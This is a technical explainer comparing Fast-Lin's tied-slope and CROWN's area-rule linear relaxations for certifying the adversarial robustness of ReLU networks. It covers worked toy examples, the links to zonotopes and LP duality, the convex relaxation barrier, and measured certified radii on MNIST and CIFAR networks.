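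When the last layer is a single row, the final pass carries one vector rather than a matrix and takes about mn² multiplications, so nearly all the work goes into the hidden layers' intervals. For a network with four layers of weights and 1,024 neurons in each layer, computing those intervals takes three matrix products with Fast-Lin and six with CROWN, at about 1.1 billion multiplications each. The binary search repeats the whole computation for every ε it tries.

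The intervals do not depend on the rival class, so at a fixed ε the same set can be used for every rival. Zhong and colleagues use a formulation that allows this by multiplying the last layer by a matrix C with one row for each comparison between classes.

### Why the score difference goes in as one row

Both papers recommend the difference row, which forces both scores to use the same input. It also lets a neuron's contributions to the two scores cancel before any line replaces the neuron.

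Suppose an unstable neuron with interval [−1, 3] enters f_c with weight 3 and f_j with weight 2. Bounding the scores separately requires a lower bound on f_c, which uses the neuron's lower line, and an upper bound on f_j, which uses its upper line. The calculation then treats the same neuron as low in one score and high in the other. With tied slopes, its contribution to the margin is

3(0.75y) − 2·0.75(y + 1) = 0.75y − 1.5.

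In the difference row, the neuron has weight 1 and uses only the lower line, so it contributes 0.75y. This is better by 1.5 for every y.

With tied slopes and the same hidden intervals, the difference row never gives a worse bound on the margin than bounding f_c and f_j separately. Fast-Lin's slopes do not depend on the signs of the coefficients, so the margin's coefficients are exactly those for f_c minus those for f_j. By the triangle inequality, the norm of this difference is at most the sum of the two norms, so the ε term is no larger. The same reasoning at each neuron shows that the constants for the upper lines are no larger either. For CROWN, comparing the lines neuron by neuron proves the same result for one hidden layer. That argument does not extend to deeper networks, because the two calculations can use different lines in earlier layers.

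### Where the lower slope enters

In the final pass, the bound on the margin uses an unstable neuron's lower slope only if the neuron's coefficient is positive. If the coefficient is negative, the bound uses the chord, which is the same in both methods. In a network with one hidden layer, the lower slopes are the only difference between Fast-Lin and CROWN, because the first layer's intervals are exact. The two methods therefore give identical bounds if every unstable neuron in that layer has a negative weight in the margin.

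The area rule either leaves a positive coefficient unchanged, as if the neuron were always on, or sets it to zero, as if the neuron were always off. Tied slopes always multiply it by a factor strictly between 0 and 1.

In deeper networks, changing a coefficient at one layer can change which line replaces a neuron in an earlier layer during the same pass. In the earlier example, with margin 2σ(y₁) − σ(y₂) + 1, if an unstable neuron in the previous layer feeds y₁ with weight 1 and y₂ with weight 2.4, its coefficient in the lower bound is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 with tied slopes and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 under the area rule. Because the signs differ, Fast-Lin replaces this neuron with its upper line and CROWN replaces it with its lower line.

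Lower slopes also act indirectly, through the intervals of later layers. Each interval has an upper and a lower limit, and LeCates and Wu note that a lower slope enters an upper bound wherever the accumulated coefficient is negative. A neuron's lower slope can therefore affect the result even when the final pass does not use it, by widening or narrowing later intervals. A narrower interval reduces the upper line's largest error, u|l|/(u − l), or removes it if the neuron becomes stable.

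A narrower interval can loosen some bounds, because it also changes the slope of the lower line. Raising l from −1 to −0.5 with u fixed at 3 increases the tied slope from 0.75 to 0.86, which moves the lower line at y = −0.5 from −0.375 down to −0.43. The area rule's jump at u = |l| can have the same effect. Lowering u from 1.1 to 0.9 with l fixed at −1 loosens the lower line for every positive y.

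## Small networks worked by hand: each rule can win

Neither slope rule is always better, even for networks with a single input, which are small enough to work out on paper. In the first examples, the input is a number x, the unperturbed input x0 is 0, and the ball is the interval from −ε to ε. All the ℓp norms agree in one dimension.

Each margin combines a ReLU with a linear term such as −2x + 1, which a ReLU network can produce from a neuron that stays active. ReLU(x + 10) equals x + 10 when x is at least −10, so −2·ReLU(x + 10) + 21 equals −2x + 1 there. Both methods represent this neuron exactly while ε is at most 10.

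### A network on which the area rule is exact

The first network has the margin

ReLU(x + 1) − 2x + 1.

For x ≥ −1 this equals 2 − x, which reaches 0 at x = 2. For smaller x it equals −2x + 1, which is positive. The minimum adversarial distortion r0 is therefore 2.

The neuron's pre-activation is x + 1, which ranges over [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. Up to ε = 1, the neuron is always on and both methods are exact. For larger ε, it is unstable, and the lower bound on the margin uses the neuron's lower line because its weight in the margin is positive.

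The area rule sets the slope to 1 because u = 1 + ε is larger than |l| = ε − 1. The lower bound is (x + 1) − 2x + 1 = 2 − x, whose minimum over the ball is 2 − ε. This is positive for every ε below 2, so CROWN certifies a radius of 2, the true r0.

With tied slopes, the lower slope is (1 + ε)/(2ε), which is less than 1. The coefficient of x in the lower bound is then negative, so the minimum is at x = ε:

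(1 + ε)²/(2ε) − 2ε + 1.

Multiplying by 2ε and setting the result to zero gives 1 + 4ε − 3ε² = 0, whose positive root is (2 + √7)/3. Fast-Lin therefore certifies a radius of about 1.549, 23% smaller than CROWN's.

At ε = 1.6, Fast-Lin gives a looser bound than the area rule. At x = 1.6, the neuron's output is 2.6 and the true margin is 0.4. Fast-Lin's tied line has slope 0.8125 and reaches only 2.11 there, so the bound is negative, 0.49 below the true margin. The area rule's line is exact at that point.

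### A network on which tied slopes win

The second network moves the bend to the other side of x0:

ReLU(x − 1) − 2x + 3.

Up to x = 1 the margin is 3 − 2x, which is at least 1. For x > 1 it is 2 − x, so r0 is again 2. The pre-activation interval is now [−1 − ε, −1 + ε], so the neuron is unstable once ε exceeds 1.

This time u is smaller than |l|, so the area rule picks slope 0. The lower bound becomes 3 − 2x, and CROWN certifies a radius of only 1.5. For tied slopes, the slope is (ε − 1)/(2ε) and the minimum is

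(ε − 1)²/(2ε) − 2ε + 3.

Multiplying by 2ε gives 1 + 4ε − 3ε² again, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of about 1.549, which is larger than CROWN's. A lower slope of 1 would do better than either rule, because it would make the lower bound 2 − x and the certified radius exactly 2.

The area rule gives a poor slope here because the neuron is off over most of its interval but on at the worst input, x = ε, and the rule does not account for that input.

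For any fixed slope a, the second network's certified radius is (3 − a)/(2 − a), which rises from 1.5 to 2 as a goes from 0 to 1. The tied slope at ε = 1.549 is only 0.177, so Fast-Lin wins with a slope far from the best value of 1.

Fast-Lin certifies the same radius on both networks because swapping u and |l| does not change the tied line's error at the ends of the interval, which is (ε² − 1)/(2ε) here. The area rule's error is zero at the long end and ε − 1 at the short end, so its bound is tighter than Fast-Lin's when the worst input is at the long end and looser when it is at the short end.

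### Mixed cases and the size of the difference

A network usually contains neurons of both kinds. Combining the two unstable neurons gives the margin ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 3x + 2, for which r0 is still 2. At x = ε, the area rule's lines have a total error of ε − 1, all from the second neuron. The tied lines' total error is (ε² − 1)/ε, which is larger by a factor of (ε + 1)/ε. CROWN certifies a radius of 1.5, and Fast-Lin about 1.366. When the worst input is at the long end as often as at the short end, the area rule does better because it minimises the sum of the two end errors.

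Two more networks show how large the difference can be. Neither has an adversarial example at any distance.

| Margin | r0 | Fast-Lin (tied slopes) | CROWN (area rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − 2x + 1 | 2 | 1.549 | 2 |
| ReLU(x − 1) − 2x + 3 | 2 | 1.549 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 3x + 2 | 2 | 1.366 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x + 1) − x + 1 | unlimited | 4.236 | at least 10 |
| ReLU(x + 0.1) + 1 | unlimited | 2.005 | 1.1 |

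In the fourth network, slope 1 makes the two x terms cancel, leaving a constant bound of 2. CROWN's radius is at least 10 only because the linear term comes from ReLU(x + 10). Replacing 10 with a larger constant can make CROWN's radius arbitrarily large, while Fast-Lin's stays at 2 + √5, or about 4.236.

In the fifth network, the neuron is on at x0, so CROWN's area rule sets the slope to 1, but the lower bound is smallest at x = −ε, where the neuron is off. Fast-Lin certifies almost twice CROWN's radius. A slope of 0 would certify every radius, since the margin is never below 1.

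The two methods can also tie. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, describe a classifier with two input variables and a V-shaped boundary, x₂ = |x₁|. They found that the "seemingly looser" Fast-Lin gives the exact minimum margin at many input points, even when some neurons are unstable.

A network can compute the margin x₂ − |x₁| as x₂ − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). Both ReLUs have negative weight, so Fast-Lin and CROWN use only the chord, which equals the ReLU at the ends of the interval. For the input (0.1, 0.42) under the ℓ∞ norm, the worst input in the ball puts x₁ at the upper end of its range, so both methods certify the true r0 of 0.16.

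Zhu and colleagues also prove that both methods are exact if, at the bound's worst input, every unstable neuron's pre-activation is at a point where the line in use touches the ReLU. These points are l and u for the upper line and 0 for the lower line. The area rule can be exact in other cases because its lower line coincides with the ReLU everywhere on one side of the origin. In the first network, for example, the pre-activation at the worst input is well above 0.

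### How a difference grows with depth

In a deeper network, the lower slope also affects the intervals of later neurons. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let a first-layer neuron have pre-activation z = x + 0.5, with the interval [−0.5, 1.5]. In the network called A here, it feeds a second-layer neuron with pre-activation

y₂ = ReLU(z) − x − 0.2.

The chord has slope 0.75. With tied slopes, the two bounds on y₂ are

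- lower: 0.75(x + 0.5) − x − 0.2 = −0.25x + 0.175, with minimum −0.075 at x = 1;
- upper: 0.75(x + 1) − x − 0.2 = −0.25x + 0.55, with maximum 0.8 at x = −1.

Fast-Lin's interval is therefore [−0.075, 0.8], so Fast-Lin treats the neuron as unstable. CROWN's area rule gives slope 1, so the lower bound is (x + 0.5) − x − 0.2 = 0.3 for every x. The upper bound is still 0.8. CROWN's interval is therefore [0.3, 0.8], which is the true range and proves that the neuron is always on.

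Two more layers show how this difference can spread. Let

y₃ = 10·ReLU(y₂) − 10·ReLU(y₂ + 10) + 100.3,

and let y₄ be the same function of y₃. Since y₂ is in fact always positive, the y₂ terms cancel and y₃ is 0.3 for every x. The same reasoning makes y₄ equal to 0.3.

CROWN finds these values exactly. Its bounds show that both ReLUs in the formula for y₃ are always on, so the backward pass gives y₂ the coefficients 10 and −10, which cancel. Fast-Lin replaces ReLU(y₂) with lines of slope 0.914, so the terms don't fully cancel. The lower line falls below y₂ by up to u|l|/(u + |l|), or 0.069, and the upper line rises above y₂ by up to |l|, or 0.075. The weight of 10 multiplies both errors, so Fast-Lin's interval for y₃ is [−0.386, 1.05].

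The third neuron now looks unstable as well, and its interval is wider than the second neuron's. Repeating the calculation gives [−2.52, 4.16] for y₄. If y₄ is the margin, CROWN certifies the radius ε = 1 and Fast-Lin does not.

The error grows because weights magnify errors from earlier layers and wider intervals make more neurons unstable, each of which adds its own error. LeCates and Wu describe both effects and warn of such a cascade when an optimiser loosens an intermediate interval. Their verifier prevents it by always using the tightest bound found so far.

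This growth depends on the weights. With weights of 4 and −4 in place of 10 and −10, and the constant adjusted to match, Fast-Lin's lower limit for y₃ would be 0.026, so the third neuron would be provably on and y₄ would come out exactly. In a wide layer, though, many modest weights can together have the same effect as one large weight. This mechanism may help explain why Zhang and colleagues measured larger average gains for CROWN on deeper networks.

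### Depth can also favour tied slopes

Network B has the same first-layer neuron, but the second pre-activation is

y₂ = ReLU(z) + 0.4.

The neuron's true range is [0.4, 1.9]. Tied slopes give a lower bound of 0.75(x + 0.5) + 0.4, which is at least 0.025, so Fast-Lin proves that the neuron is always on. The area rule's lower bound is x + 0.9, which falls to −0.1 at x = −1, so CROWN treats the neuron as unstable.

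The later layers reverse the signs used in network A:

y₃ = −10·ReLU(y₂) + 10·ReLU(y₂ + 10) − 99.7,

and y₄ is the same function of y₃. Both are again 0.3 for every x, and now Fast-Lin is exact while CROWN's intervals widen.

| Pre-activation | A: tied slopes | A: area rule | B: tied slopes | B: area rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ | [−0.075, 0.8] | [0.3, 0.8] | [0.025, 1.9] | [−0.1, 1.9] |
| y₃ | [−0.386, 1.05] | exactly 0.3 | exactly 0.3 | [−0.7, 0.3] |
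| y₄ | [−2.52, 4.16] | exactly 0.3 | exactly 0.3 | [−6.7, 3.3] |

Depth can therefore magnify an early advantage for either rule, and does not by itself favour the area rule. If CROWN gains more on deep networks in practice, it must be because the area rule gives tighter intervals more often than looser ones on those networks.

Networks A and B also show that no rule based only on l and u can always choose the best slope. The first-layer neuron has the same interval in both networks, but its best slope differs. For a lower slope a, the lower limit of y₂ is 1.5a − 1.2 in network A, which is largest at a = 1, and 0.4 − 0.5a in network B, which is largest at a = 0. A single network could contain both second-layer neurons, and the rule would have to use the same slope for both.

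### Why the special case gives no guarantee

CROWN can do worse than Fast-Lin by default, even though Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN's framework. The best slopes in the framework do at least as well as Fast-Lin's, but CROWN's default area rule may not choose them.

Papers do not always distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues call CROWN the "tighter choice" because it minimises the area between the two lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, write more cautiously that methods without the equal-slope restriction "can achieve better verification results" than Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues support the advantage of adaptive slopes with experiments, which can show that CROWN usually does better, but not that it always does.

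A smaller region guarantees a bound at least as good only if it lies inside the larger one. The area rule's region does not lie inside Fast-Lin's, because its lower line is looser than Fast-Lin's on the side of zero where the interval is shorter.

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) distinguishes lines that are tightest for one neuron from lines that are tightest for a whole network. It reports that neuron-wise tightest lines stay tightest through one layer of propagation, and that earlier work had found network-wise tightest lines for monotonous networks, such as those with no negative weights. The paper measures a neuron's tightness by an integral over the interval, but a certified radius depends on the minimum over the ball. The area rule can therefore lose even with one hidden layer, as it does on the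 second network.

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that if each neuron has exactly one line above and one below, CROWN's result is already the best that linear programming could give with those lines. The backward pass therefore does not cause the loss, and improving the result with one line on each side requires choosing different lines.

Only the best slopes in the family are certain to match or beat both rules, because the family includes both. The slopes must be optimised for the hidden intervals as well as the final pass. In network B, keeping the area rule's intervals and optimising only the final pass improves the lower bound on y₄ from −6.7 to −4.95, which is still below Fast-Lin's bound of 0.3.

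Finding good slopes requires a numerical search. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats the fixed 0-or-1 rule as a search that stops before its first step. On the second network, the search would start from slope 0. At any radius where the neuron is unstable, the bound increases with the slope at a rate of ε − 1, so each step would move the slope towards 1, where the certified radius is exact.

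## What theory proves about the choice of slopes

The hand-worked networks show that either rule can give a tighter bound than the other, and that a slope found by search can improve on both. For fixed pre-activation intervals, the best lower slopes attain the LP bound, which is the value a linear-programming solver would return if it kept the whole triangle relaxation at every unstable neuron. No method that relaxes neurons one at a time can give a tighter bound from the same intervals. The theory also explains why several groups arrived at tied slopes from different starting points.

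### Tied slopes and zonotopes

With tied slopes, the region between the two lines at an unstable neuron is a parallelogram with two vertical sides. Every point in it has an output of the form

d·y + (d|l|/2)(1 + e),

where d = u/(u − l) is the chord's slope and e is some number between −1 and 1. Setting e to −1 gives the lower line, and setting it to 1 gives the upper line. The neuron's output is therefore a linear function of its input plus an error of limited size.

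DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues presented in 2018, writes every neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each ranging over [−1, 1]. For an ℓ∞ ball, each input coordinate contributes one symbol, and each unstable ReLU adds another. The values that a layer's neurons can take together form a zonotope. Because neurons can share symbols, the zonotope captures how their values depend on one another, which separate intervals cannot do.

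Network A from the hand-worked examples shows the calculation. Its input is x = e₁, and its first neuron has pre-activation z = 0.5 + e₁ with the interval [−0.5, 1.5], so d is 0.75 and d|l|/2 is 0.1875. The expression for ReLU(z) is

0.75(0.5 + e₁) + 0.1875(1 + e₂) = 0.5625 + 0.75e₁ + 0.1875e₂.

Subtracting x and 0.2 gives the second pre-activation, y₂ = 0.3625 − 0.25e₁ + 0.1875e₂. Its range is [−0.075, 0.8], the same interval that Fast-Lin gives.

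DeepZ works forwards and Fast-Lin works backwards, but they compute the same lower bound on the margin for every ReLU network. In DeepZ's final expression for the margin, an unstable neuron contributes (A|l|/2)(1 + e), where A is Fast-Lin's coefficient on the neuron's pre-activation. The smallest value of this term is 0 if A is positive and −|A||l| if A is negative, which matches the constant in Fast-Lin's closed form. The input symbols supply the remaining term, −ε‖A(0)‖₁.

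Neurify belongs with Fast-Lin and DeepZ because it uses the same pair of lines. Salman and colleagues say the three methods differ in features other than the relaxation. For example, DeepZ rounds its arithmetic outwards to cover floating-point error, and Neurify adds a search that splits difficult cases. Salman and colleagues pair CROWN with DeepPoly on the same basis.

CROWN and DeepPoly cannot use zonotopes, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. Under the area rule, the region between the lines is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (u, u) and either (l, l) or (u, 0), so it lacks this symmetry.

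Among parallelograms, the tied slope gives the smallest area, as derived earlier. Singh and colleagues' theorem covers only enclosures that change one neuron's expression at a time. They note that minimising the volume of the whole zonotope is also possible, but would take too much computation and could not proceed neuron by neuron. Neither area nor volume is the margin, so minimising them does not necessarily give the best certificate. On the network ReLU(x + 1) − 2x + 1, a parallelogram of slope 1 has a larger area than the tied one, but its lower line is y, so it certifies the true r0 of 2, while tied slopes certify only 1.549.

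Parallel lines do have one theoretical advantage, a simple limit on their error. The true margin lies between Fast-Lin's two linear functions, so the lower bound falls short of the true minimum by at most the constant distance between them, Σ|A||l| over the unstable neurons. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, proves a general version of this limit and shows how strongly it depends on the weights. In a network with n neurons in every layer, no biases, every weight equal to n^(−p), and hidden intervals from interval arithmetic, all neurons after the first layer are always on. Only the first layer therefore introduces an error, and each later layer multiplies it by n^(1−p). The error shrinks with depth if p is above 1 and grows without limit if p is below 1.

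In the growing case, a backward pass that stops at a hidden layer and uses that layer's interval gives the exact minimum, while a pass that continues to the input can be worse by any amount. This is because the tied lower line drops below zero for negative pre-activations, while the hidden layer's interval excludes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

### The slope as a dual variable

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, reached the same layer-by-layer procedure from linear programming. Their linear programme has a variable y for each neuron's pre-activation and a variable h for its output. It minimises the margin subject to the network's linear equations and three inequalities at each unstable neuron:

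h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ d(y − l).

These inequalities describe the triangle relaxation. Every linear programme has a dual, a maximisation problem with a non-negative multiplier for each inequality. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the original minimum, and the best choice gives the minimum itself.

Suppose the quantity to minimise contains v·h, with v positive. Give the inequality h ≥ 0 a multiplier μ and the inequality h ≥ y a multiplier τ, with μ + τ = v. Then

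v·h = μh + τh ≥ τy.

The output h no longer appears, and the pre-activation y now has the coefficient τ. Setting τ = a·v gives the familiar lower line, v·h ≥ v·ay. The lower slope a is therefore the share of the weight v that goes to the inequality h ≥ y, and 1 − a is the share that goes to h ≥ 0. Wong and Kolter's free dual variable α is the same share as a.

If v is negative, the bound uses only the chord, so there is no slope to choose. Repeating this step at each layer gives backward bound propagation. Salman and colleagues show that setting α = u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin, and choosing α by CROWN's adaptive rule gives CROWN.

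Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l) and do not search for the best value. Their appendix offers a justification based on the ReLU function itself. The idea is to replace v·σ(y) in the bound by w·y for some new coefficient w, and to add the smallest value of the difference v·σ(y) − w·y over [l, u] as a constant. The difference is linear on each side of 0, so its minimum is the smallest of three values:

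- w|l|, at y = l;
- 0, at y = 0;
- (v − w)u, at y = u.

For negative v, let w = s·v. The end values are −s|v||l| and −(1 − s)|v|u, and the best s makes them equal, which gives s = u/(u − l), the chord's slope. For positive v, let w = a·v. The end values are a·v|l| and (1 − a)vu. Neither is negative when a is between 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0 for all of these slopes.

The calculation singles out the chord as the upper line but allows any lower slope from 0 to 1. The tied slope makes the two end values equal on the lower side too, but does not improve the constant. The tied slope is therefore a reasonable default, but the argument does not prove that it gives the best bound.

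### CROWN is optimal for the lines it uses

The result from *Fastened CROWN* mentioned earlier, that a linear-programming solver cannot improve on CROWN's bound with the same lines, holds under three conditions:

1. The linear programme has exactly one upper line and one lower line at each neuron.
2. It uses the same lines as CROWN.
3. Each method uses the same lines for a neuron throughout, whichever later neuron or output it is bounding. The paper calls this self-consistency.

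At the last hidden layer, the solver minimises the margin for given pre-activations by placing each output h on its lower line if h has a positive coefficient in the margin, and on its upper line if the coefficient is negative. CROWN makes the same substitution, which turns the margin into a linear function of the pre-activations. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn, until the margin is a function of the input alone.

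The linear programme also requires every pre-activation to stay within its interval [l, u], which the backward pass does not enforce. Under self-consistency, the same lines produced l and u, so no point that satisfies the earlier layers' constraints can fall outside the interval, and the requirement has no effect. If other, better lines produced l and u, the requirement can exclude some points and raise the solver's answer above CROWN's. *Fastened CROWN* reports such differences when self-consistency fails.

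Both Fast-Lin and CROWN meet the condition, because their slopes depend only on l and u.

Under a second theorem in the paper, a new set of lines gives bounds at least as good as the old set's if the new lines are at least as close to the activation function everywhere and both sets meet the self-consistency condition. The theorem does not rank tied slopes against the area rule, because every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a tightest lower line in the paper's sense. No other valid line lies above it throughout the interval.

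Self-consistency also prevents some improvements to the bounds. In networks A and B, the same first-layer neuron needed slope 1 to bound one second-layer neuron well and slope 0 to bound another. FROWN, the optimiser the paper introduces, drops this condition so that each target can have its own slopes.

### The best slopes attain the LP bound

For a network with one hidden layer, choosing the best line at each neuron gives a bound as tight as keeping the whole triangle. The argument is short and uses only a standard theorem, though no paper discussed here sets it out in this form.

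Let Y be the set of pre-activation vectors that inputs in the ball can produce. For a given y in Y, the linear programme minimises the margin by setting h_i to max(0, y_i) where the weight v_i is positive and to the chord where it is negative. Leaving out the bias and the stable neurons, which are linear anyway, the LP bound is the minimum over Y of

Σ v_i·max(0, y_i) + Σ v_i·d_i(y_i − l_i),

where the first sum covers positive weights and the second covers negative ones. Now max(0, y_i) is the largest value of a_i·y_i over all slopes a_i between 0 and 1. Define

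F(y, a) = Σ v_i·a_i·y_i + Σ v_i·d_i(y_i − l_i).

The LP bound is then min over y of max over a of F(y, a). Backward propagation reverses the order by first fixing the slopes a and then minimizing over y. The bound with the best slopes is therefore max over a of min over y of F(y, a).

Fixing the slopes first can never give a larger value, because the worst y can then respond to them. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two orders give the same value if F is linear in each argument separately, up to a constant, and both arguments range over closed, bounded, convex sets. All of these conditions hold here. The best lower slopes therefore attain the LP bound exactly. (Under the ℓ2 norm the ball is round, so the problem is a convex programme and not strictly a linear one, but the argument is the same.)

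The theorem also identifies the best slopes. At the relaxed problem's worst point, a neuron with positive weight needs slope 1 if its pre-activation is positive and slope 0 if it is negative, and may need an intermediate slope if it is 0.

Consider the margin

ReLU(x) − x/4 + 0.2,

with x0 = 0. It is never below 0.2, which it reaches at x = 0, so no adversarial example exists. With a lower slope a, the bound is 0.2 − |a − 1/4|ε.

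| Lower slope | Bound on the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 − ε/4 | 0.8 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | unlimited |
| 1/2 (tied slopes) | 0.2 − ε/4 | 0.8 |
| 1 (area rule) | 0.2 − 3ε/4 | 0.267 |

Only the slope 1/4 attains the LP bound. A search restricted to slopes 0 and 1 would miss it.

With the hidden intervals fixed, the same argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time. At the last hidden layer, Y becomes the set of pre-activation vectors that the relaxed earlier layers allow, which is still convex. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum leaves a linear function to minimise over Y. This is a linear programme of the same kind with one layer fewer, so the exchange can be repeated until only the input is left. The largest bound over all lower slopes in the final pass therefore equals the LP bound at any depth. Wong and Kolter's main theorem gives the same result, since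 it identifies the maximum of their bound over α with the dual of the linear programme.

The argument assumes that each interval contains every pre-activation that the relaxed earlier layers allow, as intervals from backward passes do. A verifier that splits a neuron into cases may impose narrower limits, and then even the best slopes can fail to reach the linear programme's bound. The following example comes from Salman and colleagues, who use it for another purpose. Let x range over [−1, 1], let h be the relaxed output of ReLU(x), and impose the limits [0, 1] on y₂ = h − 1. The chord gives h ≤ (x + 1)/2, so y₂ can reach 0 only if x = 1. A linear programme that minimises x therefore returns 1, but a backward pass that bounds x from below returns −1 whatever the slopes, because x does not depend on y₂.

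Finding the best slopes is also harder in deep networks. With one hidden layer, the bound is a concave function of the slopes, so every local maximum is a global maximum. With more layers, the bound multiplies slopes from different layers, and *Fastened CROWN* shows that the search over lines is generally non-convex. The theory guarantees that slopes attaining the LP bound exist, but not that gradient steps will find them.

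The LP bound is a limit only for the intervals it starts from, so different intervals can give a better bound. In network B, optimising only the final pass gave −4.95, which by the result above is the LP bound for the intervals from CROWN's area rule. Fast-Lin's narrower intervals gave 0.3. Here, even a full linear-programming solver would give a weaker bound than Fast-Lin if it started from CROWN's intervals.

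Solving a linear programme for every hidden neuron's l and u, layer by layer, as well as for the output, gives the highest possible lower bound. Narrowing an interval always gives a triangle that lies inside the old one, even though it can make an individual lower line looser. Each layer's intervals are therefore the narrowest that the triangle relaxation allows, and no choice of slopes anywhere in the network can give a higher final bound. Choosing the best slopes separately for each hidden neuron's l and u attains this bound. On network B, this shows that y₂ is at least 0.4, so the neuron is always on and the bound on y₄ is the exact value, 0.3.

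### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues extend this limit to a much larger family of methods. Their framework replaces each activation function with a region that has a convex lower boundary and a concave upper boundary. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method all fit this framework. For a ReLU, every such region contains the triangle, so no method that minimises over these regions can exceed the LP bound for the same intervals.

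Duality does not get around this. One can attach multipliers to the original problem, with the exact ReLUs still in place, and maximise the resulting bound, but Salman and colleagues prove that this gives the same value as the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation. The multipliers separate the problem into one small minimisation per neuron, each of a linear function over the points (y, σ(y)) of the neuron's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it, so replacing the ReLU by its triangle leaves the dual unchanged. The triangle's corners are at y = l, 0 and u, the same three points that appeared in Wong and Kolter's justification for α.

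The theorem has two assumptions:

- The boundaries of each region must have limited steepness over the interval. This ensures that the relaxed problem and its dual have equal values, even where the usual textbook condition for equality, a point strictly inside all the inequalities, fails.
- No two outputs of an activation layer may depend on the same input to that layer. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers satisfy this, as does max-pooling over separate windows, but max-pooling over overlapping windows does not.

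Salman and colleagues call the shared limit a convex relaxation barrier. They used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how far below r0 it lies on trained networks.

The barrier applies to methods that relax each neuron separately. A simple margin shows what they lose:

1.2 − max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

The margin 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂) has a true minimum of 0.2 for inputs in [0, 1]². A ReLU network can compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1]. Because the ReLU has a negative weight in the margin, the bound replaces it with the chord, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives a lower bound of 0.7 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, which falls to −0.3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The bound does not use the lower slope, so Fast-Lin, CROWN and the linear programme all give −0.3 and fail to certify the margin as positive.

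Encoding the maximum differently cannot fully remove the problem. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that no finite ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) with exact bounds under the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. By contrast, any convex, piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a network for which even a fixed lower slope of 0 gives exact bounds, although the triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially more of the networks that compute such a function.

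The theorem does not cover several kinds of method. Some relax a group of neurons jointly, or relax a ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it. Baader and colleagues show that, with one layer of neurons, joint relaxations can handle every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable exactly. Semidefinite programming, a more general form of convex optimisation, can also account for interactions within a layer. However, Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron.

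Splitting also gets past the barrier. In the example, one can split the inputs into those with x₁ ≥ x₂ and the rest. The ReLU is always on in the first part, where the margin is 1.2 − x₁, and always off in the second, where the margin is 1.2 − x₂. The minimum is 0.2 in both parts, and neither calculation needs a slope.

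## Measurements on fixed networks

No theorem ranks tied slopes against the area rule on trained networks, so comparing them requires running both on the same networks, images and rival classes. The direct comparisons date from 2018 and 2019, when a network with 10,000 neurons was large for this kind of proof. Current verifiers can search for better slopes, but most measurements of the two fixed rules come from those years.

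### The same networks, images and targets

Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on the networks that Weng and colleagues had trained and released with Fast-Lin. Three of them classify MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits), and three classify CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes). The label 4×[1024] means four layers of weights with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, so a 2×[1024] network has one hidden layer. Both papers use the same 100 random test images, skipping any that the network misclassifies, and the same randomly drawn rival classes. Fast-Lin's average radii in the two papers agree almost to the last printed digit, which is good evidence that the inputs were the same.

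Each network has nine settings, which combine three norms with three choices of the rival class that the attacker aims for. The rival is the runner-up (the class with the second-highest score), a random class or the least likely class. The radii below are averages for the ℓ∞ norm and a random rival. The last column gives the range of CROWN's gain over all nine settings.

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Gain, all settings |
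|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 9% | 8–10% |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 16% | 15–17% |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 18–22% |
| CIFAR 5×[2048] | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 21–26% |
| CIFAR 6×[2048] | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 27% | 24–28% |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 24–27% |

CROWN has a larger average than Fast-Lin in all 54 combinations of network and setting. The gain varies little between norms but considerably between networks.

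On every network except the shallowest, the gain rises as the rival class gets less likely. On CIFAR 7×[1024] under ℓ∞, it is 24% for the runner-up, 26% for a random class and 27% for the least likely class. The certified radius is also larger for unlikely rivals, and a larger ball makes more neurons unstable, so the two rules can differ at more neurons. This may explain the trend, but nobody has tested it.

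The runner-up figures matter most in practice because a user normally wants to rule out a change to any class, and the runner-up is usually the easiest to reach. On MNIST 3×[1024], Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius is 0.01830 against the runner-up and 0.01808 against all classes. The gains of 26% and 28% that Zhang and colleagues give in their introduction and appendix, respectively, therefore slightly overstate the improvement such a user would see.

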